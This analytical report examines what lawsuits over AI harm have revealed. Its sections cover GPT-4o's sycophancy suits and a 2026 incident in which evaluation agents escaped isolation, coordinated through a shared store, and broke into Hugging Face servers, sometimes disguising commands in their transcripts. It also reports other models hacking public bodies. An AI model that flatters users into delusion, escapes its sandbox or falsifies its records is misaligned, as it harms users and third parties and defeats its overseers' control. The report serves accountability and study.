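American federal law does not specifically regulate litigation funders, and no nationwide rule makes plaintiffs reveal that they have one. Some courts have their own rules, including the federal court in New Jersey and one federal judge in Delaware, which both require parties to identify their funders. Congressman Darrell Issa's Litigation Transparency Act of 2025 would require disclosure in federal civil suits nationwide.

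Supporters of disclosing outside funding told GAO in 2024 that disclosure could reveal foreign funders, or a judge's investment in a company involved in the case. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *What you need to know about third party litigation funding (TPLF)* adds that even class members may not know that a funder expects to profit from their suit. Opponents, including some judges, said that funding has no bearing on who is right. Several also feared that disclosing the amount would show a defendant how long the plaintiff could afford to fight.

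Naming a funder may not be enough, because the fund's own investors can remain hidden. Civitas' *Litigation Nation*, a British critique, points this out, though it accepts that honestly disclosed funding can improve access to justice. In AI suits, a rival developer could also secretly pay for a suit to obtain a competitor's training methods or delay its next model. A protective order would limit what the rival could see, but a judge who didn't know the rival was involved would have little reason to take special care.

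A tax could reduce funding more than disclosure would. In 2025 Senator Thom Tillis proposed a special tax on funders' profits, and the Senate's version of that year's budget bill set the rate at 31.8%. The Senate dropped the tax after its parliamentarian ruled that it did not belong in a budget bill. If the funder in the publishers' suit paid 31.8% of its profit when it won and could deduct nothing when it lost, its average profit would fall from $20 million to about $11.7 million. The publishers might still find a funder, but plaintiffs with a lower chance of success might not.

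Federal efforts to regulate litigation funding stalled in 2025, partly because funders had found allies among conservative non-profits, according to Bloomberg Law's *Four Big Questions for the Litigation Finance Industry in 2026* (2025). Miller, Provance and Stride (2026) wrote in May that battles over disclosure "abound". In California, where many of the AI suits are, some trial lawyers support a bill to stop private equity firms and hedge funds from dictating strategy in cases they fund.

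### Who pays for the suits against AI developers

*Bartz v. Anthropic*, which produced the largest settlement so far, is an ideal claim from an investor's perspective. Authors sued Anthropic, the developer of Claude, for downloading their books from pirate libraries. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that training a model on books could be lawful but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. He then certified a class. That September, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion for about 480,000 books, or roughly $3,000 each.

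Copyright law made this claim valuable. An author with a registered copyright does not have to prove lost sales. A court can instead award at least $750 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, so Anthropic faced damages of between about $360 million and $72 billion. The authors could also prove every claim in the class with the same evidence, the company's own copies of the files.

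If 480,000 subscribers claimed that a month of a sycophantic chatbot was not worth the $20 they paid, even a full refund would total only $9.6 million, less than 1% of the *Bartz* settlement. The developer would argue that many of them found the chatbot useful and that each had a different conversation.

*Bartz* also revealed little about how Claude behaves, because it concerned how Anthropic had obtained books, which was the company's decision and not an alignment failure. Copyright suits can produce evidence about model behaviour as a by-product. OpenAI, for example, had to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations. But the plaintiffs are looking for copied text, and a protective order limits what else they can do with them.

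The plaintiffs' lawyers in *Bartz* expected to be paid out of the recovery, as is usual in American class actions. Large companies can pay for their own lawsuits. The New York Times reported that it spent $10.8 million on its generative AI litigation in 2024 alone, close to the cost of the invented suits above.

People who say that ChatGPT harmed their health have relied on injury lawyers who work for a share of the recovery, and on the Tech Justice Law Project, a non-profit group. These suits can make economic sense even though they concern a model's behaviour. Suppose 100 plaintiffs each have a 40% chance of recovering $3 million, and a coordinated proceeding lets them share $10 million in costs for experts and discovery. Lawyers who took a third of the recovery would receive $40 million on average. A suit over a model's behaviour is hard to finance when the harm to each person is small.

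But the lawyers would be taking a bigger risk than the average suggests, because one ruling on a legal question common to all 100 suits could defeat them all. Having many clients therefore protects the lawyers less than having many unrelated cases would.

No outside funder has publicly said it is backing the suits over GPT-4o, but an investor could be financing one of the law firms through a portfolio deal without the public knowing. Law professor Steinitz (2023) told a congressional committee that funding sometimes works as venture capital for new law firms. A firm specialising in AI failures could use such money to hire data scientists before winning a case.

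Charities are the most plausible backers for a claim like the shopping-assistant users', because they can value what the public learns as well as the money. But $10 million would also pay for extensive outside testing, and testers would not have to wait for a judge. They could ask the assistant to compare prices thousands of times and check whether it actually did. A charity would have a stronger reason to sue if it suspected that the developer already knew about the false comparisons, because outside testing would not reveal what the developer's staff had written about them.

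## What have the lawsuits over chatbot harm brought out?

By December 2026, lawsuits had made public many disturbing conversations between chatbots and their users, mostly from records that users or their families already had. But they had not yet made public any internal document explaining why GPT-4o flattered people. OpenAI itself disclosed the flattery, and its employees later told journalists how it had happened.

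### The suits up to December 2026

Megan Garcia brought the first prominent suit in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, took his own life. He had spent months talking to a chatbot on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters. Garcia alleged that the chatbot had drawn him into an emotional and sexual relationship. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed, including negligence and defective design, and refused to let the company appeal early, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

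In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle her case and several brought by other families. They did not publish the terms. The settlement meant there was no trial at which Garcia's lawyers could present whatever they had found in discovery.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They claim that ChatGPT was defectively designed and that OpenAI failed to warn users about it. Adam first used the chatbot for schoolwork. The Raines allege that it became his "confidant and therapist" (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*) and discouraged him from telling his family how he felt.

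In its answer that November, OpenAI denied responsibility and blamed Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT. It said the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says the company trains ChatGPT to calm people in distress and guide them towards real-world support. A chatbot that encouraged a suicidal teenager would be acting against that intention, which would be an alignment failure whatever the terms of use said.

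Seven more suits followed on 6 November 2025, on behalf of six adults and a 17-year-old. Fortune (2025) reported that four of the seven had died by suicide. The claims included wrongful death, negligence, assisted suicide and involuntary manslaughter, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). The plaintiffs' lawyers asked for one judge to hear these suits and the Raines'. Five of these eight cases were over deaths, and the people who died were aged 16 to 48 (The Volokh Conspiracy, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026).

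OpenAI supported the request to coordinate the cases, but the Raines opposed it. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) granted it on 3 February 2026 for what were by then 12 cases. The lawyers who had asked for coordination expected discovery to involve terabytes of data. But the order paused the cases and barred any motions about discovery until a permanent judge took over, so coordination initially delayed a search for documents that it might later speed up.

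That judge, Ethan Schulman, was still organising the plaintiffs' side in August. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that he appointed four lead lawyers, a liaison lawyer and a six-member steering committee, and warned them not to duplicate work. The suits now also name Microsoft as a defendant. There is no public sign yet of a trial date, a ruling on whether the claims are legally sound, or an order to hand over particular documents.

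The proceeding has grown to 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). These individual suits mostly claim product liability, negligence and wrongful death, and OpenAI replies that ChatGPT is a service, not a product. Bernard and Hendrix describe a proposed class action, filed in October, over OpenAI's collection of children's data, not the chatbot's behavior.

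In another California suit, a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking (Carroll, 2026, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*). The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege in a separate California suit that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Bad medical advice may have a different cause from flattery, so evidence about one might reveal little about the other.

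Two suits concern Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Soelberg's estate alleges that ChatGPT confirmed his belief that she was spying on him, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. His estate's suit is in federal court, while hers is among the coordinated state cases. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to halt the federal suit because he doubted that the state case would settle everything, Daily Journal (2026) reported. If one suit stalls, the estate in the other might still obtain OpenAI's records of the same conversations.

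In another federal suit, in Florida, the plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. In September 2026, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The judge does not appear to have ruled yet.

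### How GPT-4o's sycophancy came to light

GPT-4o's flattery is the best-documented alignment failure in any of these suits, so it is a good test of what lawsuits reveal first.

| When | What became public | How |
|---|---|---|
| Late April 2025 | ChatGPT was praising absurd ideas, and "the last couple of" updates had made it too flattering | Users' complaints, then a post by Sam Altman |
| 2 May 2025 | A new training score had probably weakened the check on flattery; OpenAI had no launch test for it; some testers had been uneasy | OpenAI's own post |
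| June 2025 | Some users had sunk into delusions over long periods of conversation | A New York Times article about individual users |
| 26 August 2025 | ChatGPT's conversations with Adam Raine | The Raines' complaint |
| 6 November 2025 | The experiences of seven more users | Seven complaints |
| Late November 2025 | Staff had objected to the April update, and OpenAI had replaced it with a version that was also too flattering | Interviews with employees |
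| Up to December 2026 | Nothing yet | Documents that a court forced OpenAI to produce |

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI staff for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. They found that the first warning came in March 2025, when Altman and other leaders received a burst of odd emails from people who thought ChatGPT understood them better than any person had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it.

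For the April update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o and tested the best few on some users. Users preferred one version, called HH, and were more likely to come back to it every day, according to four employees. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then gave HH a "vibe check" and thought it was too eager to praise people and keep them talking. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI released HH anyway on Friday 25 April. That Sunday it decided to go back to the March version, GG.

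This goes well beyond OpenAI's post of 2 May, which mentioned the uneasy testers but not the Slack channel. It is also fairly strong evidence, because several executives spoke under their own names and the reporters had more than one source for the most awkward details. Some employees spoke anonymously for fear of losing their jobs, which suggests they were not simply repeating the company's account.

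The investigation also helps show whether the flattery was an alignment failure or a business decision. The flattery began as a training accident, which makes it an alignment failure. But OpenAI chose HH partly because people kept returning to it. It then kept GG, which Altman also thought was too flattering, because an older version would have been worse at maths, science and coding. Keeping GG looks more like a business decision.

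Older warnings came out in the same way. In 2020, before ChatGPT existed, Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how its technology answered questions about suicide and eating disorders. She found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told the reporters that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She would be a very useful witness for a plaintiff trying to prove negligence, and the lawyers learned of her views without a court order.

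In July 2025, before any of the suits against OpenAI, four former government technologists raised questions in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), and the answers are still missing. They asked what OpenAI had known about sycophancy before 25 April, who had authorised the update's release, how the update had scored on safety measures, and what the company had changed afterwards. They noted that OpenAI had described its fixes only in general terms and had not arranged an independent check.

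Employees have since partly answered the first question. But the public still does not know who approved HH, what its scores were, or what the team wrote on Slack. Discovery could probably supply all of this.

### What the complaints added

Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before OpenAI released HH, an update it withdrew after four days. The other four people whose deaths led to the first eight coordinated cases died that summer, after the withdrawal. If ChatGPT contributed to these deaths, HH cannot be the whole explanation.

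The complaints therefore suggest that the failure lasted longer than the one OpenAI described in May 2025, but journalists had reported it first. The June article in The New York Times described a man whom ChatGPT had encouraged to believe he was living in a false reality, and another who became attached to the chatbot and died after charging at police with a knife. By November, the paper had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine had been hospitalized and three had died. At that point, OpenAI faced only a handful of suits over such harm.

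The Raine complaint gave an unusually detailed account of how one teenager's conversations changed over several months. Readers could see how a chatbot that suggested a crisis line might also encourage secrecy, which a general warning about "sycophancy" would not have conveyed. However, the family's lawyers chose which passages to quote. OpenAI called them "selective portions" and gave the court the transcripts under seal. By mid-December 2025, according to OpenAI, the family wanted to keep only some of the transcripts secret.

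If the court releases most of the transcripts, outsiders could count how often ChatGPT encouraged Adam to get help and how often it discouraged him. They could also check whether its answers got worse as the conversations went on. This would be useful because researchers rarely see months of a vulnerable person's chats.

The seven suits of November 2025 alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative". GPT-4o came out in May 2024, almost a year before the HH update. The Washington Post had reported in July 2024 that some employees thought the company had rushed the model's safety tests, so the allegation of a rushed release was not new. A written warning from 2024 about sycophancy in particular would be new and important, but the plaintiffs' lawyers have not yet made one public.

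One of the newest suits may give the public information about more recent models. Charbel Habib, a civil engineer in Lebanon, sued in October 2026 over the death of his 15-year-old son, Mathias, that April. He alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor, raised dark ideas that Mathias had not asked about, and romanticised the deaths of ancient thinkers. Habib told KQED that the words "eudaimonia", a Greek term for living well, and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three sessions (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*). The complaint also alleges that when Mathias asked in March whether he should kill himself, ChatGPT did not end the conversation or alert anyone.

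OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so these last conversations were probably with a newer model. If the complaint is accurate, a similar failure persisted despite OpenAI's attempts to fix it. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the non-profit Common Sense Media had seen a hint of this in October 2025. They found that GPT-5, GPT-4o's successor, was much better at recognising mental illness but could not pick up harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

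A complaint about one user cannot show how common a failure is. OpenAI itself published the best figures in October 2025, after analysing a sample of conversations. It estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, those percentages would mean about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

These figures do not show that ChatGPT made anybody ill, because some people in any group that large will have such symptoms anyway. To measure the chatbot's effect, researchers would have to compare similar people who used different versions of it. OpenAI has the records to attempt this.

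### Did OpenAI's systems flag dangerous conversations?

Several plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's software detected danger and that nobody acted. If staff saw the warnings, people at OpenAI knew about the failure and the company did not disclose it.

The Raines allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm. They also argue that the company could have stopped the conversations, since it already blocked requests for copyrighted material. But OpenAI lets outside developers use a similar filter, so anyone with a copy of a conversation can run the filter on it afterwards. A high score from that filter shows that software could recognise the danger, but not that an alarm went off at the time or that an employee saw it.

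Citing employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child abuse material, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress. Software may still have scored Adam's messages without sending the results to a person. The company's logs would show what happened.

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post acknowledging that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. This was probably the most useful fact about the model to emerge around the suit, because it helps explain how a chatbot could pass short tests and still fail a user after months. The post also disclosed that the company sent conversations about harming other people to human reviewers, who could ban the user. The New York Times also published an article about Adam that day, so the suit, the article or both may have prompted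 the post.

The most specific evidence about a flag comes from a stalking victim who sued in April 2026 under the name Jane Doe. Her complaint is about a former boyfriend, a 53-year-old entrepreneur who came to believe he had invented a cure for sleep apnoea. She alleges that GPT-4o rated him a "level 10 in sanity" and told him powerful people were watching him. She also alleges that it wrote dozens of mock psychological reports about her, including one that gave him an integrity score of 96% and her 26%, and that he used the reports to harass her.

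OpenAI closed the man's account on 28 August 2025 for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, according to emails quoted in the complaint. He appealed, and the company upheld its decision that day. The next day it told him it had made a mistake and restored his access. In November, Doe reported to OpenAI that he was using ChatGPT to stalk her. A support worker called her report "extremely serious and troubling", but she says she heard nothing more. Police arrested the man in January 2026, and prosecutors charged him with making bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him unfit to stand trial.

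The emails are good evidence that OpenAI flagged the account and then reopened it. Doe's lawyers say the company had never publicly mentioned this category of flag. But Doe already had the emails, because the man had copied her in on them, so they did not come from discovery. The Wall Street Journal had also reported a similar case two months earlier, in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the account of a person who later carried out a mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge, in Canada, and employees had debated whether to warn the police.

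Doe's evidence does not fully support parts of her account. The complaint alleges that a human reviewer restored the account even though it contained a conversation called "Violence list expansion". The emails it quotes do not identify the reviewer or show what that person read. Doe knows the title from a screenshot the man sent her around 25 September, four weeks after the review, so the conversation may not have existed when OpenAI reviewed the account.

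The flag could also have been a false alarm. The man wrote constantly about breathing and suffocation, and a filter might have misclassified this as research into chemical weapons. If so, OpenAI could have been right to withdraw the accusation and still have overlooked how ill he was. Doe does not have the man's chat logs, and only OpenAI's records or his own could show which messages set off the filter.

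The stalking was misuse, and OpenAI chose to reopen the account. Only GPT-4o's endorsement of the user's delusions looks like an alignment failure, and a court might find OpenAI liable without deciding why the model endorsed them. OpenAI responded to the suit by citing its work with clinicians and its efforts to train ChatGPT to recognise distress, Bloomberg Government reported.

Another plaintiff, Paul Hebert, alleges that OpenAI did not respond to four notifications about suicide that he sent in 2025 (Tech Observer). If his lawyers and Doe's could get records of all such reports and how staff handled them, they could find out whether these were isolated mistakes. The Florida State University case may depend on similar records. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, and a flag on his account would make that harder to believe.

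### What the companies changed

Character.AI and OpenAI both added protections after families sued them. By the day after Sewell Setzer's mother filed her suit, Character.AI had announced new safety measures, including a pop-up that directed users to a suicide helpline. In December 2024, days after two more families sued, the company announced a separate model for teenagers. In November 2025 it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

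Garcia's suit may have prompted that last change, but the company had other reasons to make it. In its announcement, it cited news reports and questions from regulators. California had just passed a law on companion chatbots, and the day before the announcement, senators had introduced a bill to ban them for minors. Any of these might have been enough, though the suits may also have helped bring about the law and the bill.

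OpenAI's biggest improvement came before the Raines sued. On 7 August 2025 it released GPT-5, which flattered users less and pushed back against delusions. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, had told staff about the company's work for vulnerable users in June. The Raine suit cannot have caused either, though a general fear of lawsuits might have.

Other changes came after the suit. Within about a week, OpenAI announced parental controls, which can alert parents if a child seems to be planning self-harm. By late November it was also searching conversations for discussions of suicide, had updated its model to recognise distress better, and planned to check users' ages. The suit is a more plausible cause of these changes, particularly the parental controls, because they address what the Raines said had gone wrong. But the press was covering the same problem, and California's attorney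 general was asking about it.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in February 2026, two weeks after a hearing at which a judge agreed to coordinate the 12 suits over the model. OpenAI's explanation was that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The suits and the low use were each a good reason to withdraw the model, so the timing alone doesn't show that the suits were the cause.

Meanwhile, commercial pressure pushed OpenAI the other way. Some users complained that GPT-5 was cold. In October 2025, less than two months after the Raines sued, Altman said the company had dealt with the serious mental health problems and ChatGPT could become friendlier again. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange". One goal was to raise the number of daily users by 5% before the end of the year. Fear of lawsuits evidently did not stop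 the company from pursuing engagement, though it may have made the company more cautious in doing so.

A comparison with developers that had not been sued over similar harm would help show whether the lawsuits led to the protections. If those companies introduced parental controls and distress checks at the same time, press coverage or regulation would be the more likely cause. Some precautions clearly did not depend on a suit, since Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy by 2022, two years before Garcia sued. Internal messages about why OpenAI introduced each protection would be stronger evidence than the dates, and the plaintiffs' lawyers could ask for them.

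## Can lawsuits reach AI agents that act against instructions?

Non-profit groups have brought two suits against AI developers over agents that broke into other organisations' computers. By December 2026, neither suit had revealed a new incident. The complaints rely on facts that Hugging Face, OpenAI, outside researchers and journalists had already published. To force further disclosure, the plaintiffs will probably have to persuade a judge that they are entitled to sue and that a developer can be liable for hacking that no person ordered.

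### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. In a test called ExploitGym, each agent had to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and bring back a "flag", data that proved it had succeeded. OpenAI turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It tried to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet.

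METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later investigated what went wrong. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that many of the agents that caused trouble had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, in which the specified flaw could not be exploited. These agents looked for ways to cheat. They all downloaded software from the same internal store, Artifactory, and discovered that they could leave messages for each other there. About 1,200 agents eventually posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

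Within hours the agents worked out how to generate the flags. But in their written reasoning, they assumed that the scoring program would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone. Instead, about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly, it seems, to find out how the scoring worked.

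OpenAI described the attack in a technical report on 26 August. The agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory and found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

This was an alignment failure as well as a security failure. OpenAI had asked the models to hack, but not to hack Hugging Face, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* describes their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Training may have contributed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in one training run, agents increasingly exploited their surroundings when their tools didn't work, and sometimes earned a reward for it.

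Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said the company's monitoring had caught the intrusion. The company had told law enforcement but did not know which model was behind the attack. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to a separate break-in by agents on its own systems. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

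If OpenAI had missed its connection to the hack or kept quiet about it, a lawsuit might have exposed that connection. Hugging Face's investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server, and an American company that does not know who hacked it can sue an unnamed defendant and then subpoena the online services the hacker used. But OpenAI came forward five days after Hugging Face's announcement, much sooner than a court could have forced it to.

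### What OpenAI had already noticed

OpenAI's report is unusually frank about the warnings that came before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory | Around this time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of Artifactory | A monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
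| 4–5 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Staff discovered the takeover, shut the system down and added protections |
| 7–9 July | Built a new message board and got back onto the internet | OpenAI had restarted its hacking tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July |

Before the attack, this failure was partly undisclosed and partly unnoticed. Some employees had seen agents evade their restrictions, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages. The company concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

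The report does not name the people who saw the warnings in May, or explain whom they told or why the on-call staff thought the test could continue after the June alert. Lawyers could ask for the messages and question the staff under oath. The answers would matter a great deal to any claim that OpenAI had been careless.

### How far METR could look

METR's team first arrived at OpenAI on 29 July, eight days after the company's announcement. Over three visits totalling six days, the team obtained about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. The news organisations suing OpenAI had to wait far longer for ChatGPT logs.

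Wijk and colleagues corrected part of OpenAI's first account. OpenAI (2026) had stated in July that the models broke in to get the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the scoring worked. The difference matters for preventing a repeat, because hiding the answers better would not have removed the main reason for the break-in.

But OpenAI, which had set the limits of the investigation, could also remove any non-public information from the published version. Wijk and colleagues report that, except where they noted it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge that some of their editing was influenced by the worry that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, whereas a plaintiff's lawyer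 would not have that worry.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since said that a fuller investigation would need complete transcripts, interviews with staff, searches of the training data, and the ability to run the models. Discovery could in principle provide all of these. METR would also like developers to retrain models without parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes, but a judge would be much less likely to order that.

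Much of the evidence should still exist. OpenAI locked the model away instead of deleting it. The state attorneys general who wrote to the company in August also told it to preserve everything related to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026).

But some of that evidence may be unreliable because the agents tampered with it. In roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent had disguised a command so that the record showed a different one. The changes were small, but a lawyer who obtained such transcripts would need an expert to compare them with other records.

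### More incidents, mostly at public bodies

In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing, Axios reported. By late September there were reports of tens of thousands of other possible incidents (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). These had yet to be examined, so the number of real break-ins could be far smaller.

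The non-profits' November complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, cites news reports of some of the known incidents. According to these reports, OpenAI's agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and got into an Australian government health database, an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and Claude got around a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts.

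All four targets were public bodies, which can turn to an attorney general or another government lawyer. A class action would also be awkward because the agents did something different to each victim. Many victims may never sue. Someone who finds a strange login in a server's records would probably suspect an ordinary hacker, and even Hugging Face, whose staff are AI experts, could not tell whose model had attacked it. The developer may hold the only record connecting the incidents, which makes this a scattered failure like a chatbot's flattery.

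### The hacking suit against OpenAI

On 29 September 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit that litigates over risks from AI and biotechnology, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. LASST alleges that the break-in violated California's computer-crime law and that OpenAI therefore broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets plaintiffs challenge business practices that violate other laws.

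LASST wants an order forbidding OpenAI to access computers without authorisation, whether directly or through its agents. It does not ask for damages, which the Unfair Competition Law does not allow, so an outside funder would have no reason to pay for the suit. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit", and no judge appears to have ruled on it yet.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the complaint's account of the attack comes largely from OpenAI's and METR's reports, which were a month old when LASST sued. LASST alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were "running amok", as Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* puts it, but the main public evidence for this is the warnings that OpenAI itself disclosed. So far LASST has contributed a legal argument but no new facts about the agents.

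### Can LASST sue over someone else's injury?

Hugging Face is the obvious plaintiff because it had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and hire forensic specialists. California's computer-crime law lets the owner of a computer sue for such losses, and the federal law does too if the losses reach $5,000.

Hugging Face has not sued. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that there was "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI also gave Hugging Face special access to its security models and helped with the investigation. Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, has cited "structural reasons" for Hugging Face's inaction but did not explain them. One might be that AI companies need each other's products and goodwill. If so, the businesses that agents harm most often could be among the least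 willing to sue.

To sue under the Unfair Competition Law, a private plaintiff such as LASST must show that it lost money or property itself. LASST alleges that its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, campaigners and the public about the break-in.

A 2023 California Supreme Court decision supports this argument. The court let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna after the association's staff had spent 200 to 250 hours responding to an Aetna policy, not counting time spent preparing the suit. OpenAI could reply that explaining AI incidents is LASST's normal work, so the break-in created no extra work for it. In federal court, LASST would probably lose on this point, because the US Supreme Court held in 2024 that an organisation cannot gain the right to sue simply by spending money to oppose something.

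### Did OpenAI "knowingly" hack anyone?

California's computer-crime law applies to anyone who "knowingly" accesses a computer without permission or causes someone else to. Suppose a shop sends an agent to collect prices from its competitors' websites, and the agent uses a leaked password to enter a private database. The shop knowingly sent the agent but did not know about the password, so a court would have to decide whether the shop "knowingly" caused the unauthorized access.

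Another California law, in force since January 2026, bars a developer from arguing in its defense that its AI "autonomously caused the harm", so OpenAI could not simply blame the agents. But LASST must still prove what OpenAI knew, and OpenAI can argue that the attack was unforeseeable. The law also refers to harm "to the plaintiff", so OpenAI may argue that it does not apply because the agents harmed Hugging Face, not LASST.

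LASST claims that the agents themselves acted knowingly. There is fairly good evidence for this, because METR found agents that described the attack in their reasoning as unethical and outside their task. Courts often treat a company as knowing what its employees learn at work, but they have no settled rule for an AI agent's written reasoning, and a judge may be reluctant to treat it as the company's state of mind.

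LASST also alleges that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", Lotz reports. Wilful blindness means suspecting the truth and deliberately avoiding confirmation of it. The June decision to let the test continue and the restart on 7 July both support LASST's claim. But OpenAI had investigated the July takeover, closed the routes it found and reported the flaw to Artifactory's maker before the agents escaped through a different flaw. The public evidence suggests carelessness more than wilful blindness, though the staff's messages could change that.

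Carelessness would be enough for a negligence claim, but only if the risk was foreseeable. By 7 July OpenAI had strong reason to expect that its agents would try to reach the internet again. It is less clear that it should have expected 700 of them to attack another company together, although it had trained and tested these models on hacking. In negligence cases, California courts also often refuse damages for purely financial losses, which probably made up most of Hugging Face's losses.

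### The suit to stop frontier development

On 12 November 2026, four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. LASST is one of the organisations representing them.

These plaintiffs also rely on the Unfair Competition Law, but they make a much broader claim, that building AI systems nobody can reliably control is an unfair practice and a public nuisance. They want a court to stop the companies from developing more advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). There is no sign yet of a ruling.

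This complaint also draws on public material, including the news reports about agents and statements by the companies' own leaders. For example, it quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who estimated a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Such remarks show that the companies take the danger seriously, but they are predictions and do not reveal how any existing model behaves.

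Discovery in this case could reveal far more than in LASST's, because the plaintiffs' claim is about control in general. They could ask all five companies for their records of agents that had escaped or disobeyed, and perhaps compare how often this happens at each. In California's state courts, plaintiffs can usually request documents ten days after serving the complaint, even if the defendant is asking the judge to dismiss the case, though the judge can pause discovery. But the order the plaintiffs want would halt much of an industry, and a judge may well decide that legislators should make that choice.

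Public enforcers have sued only OpenAI. When California sued four days later, the company objected that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*).

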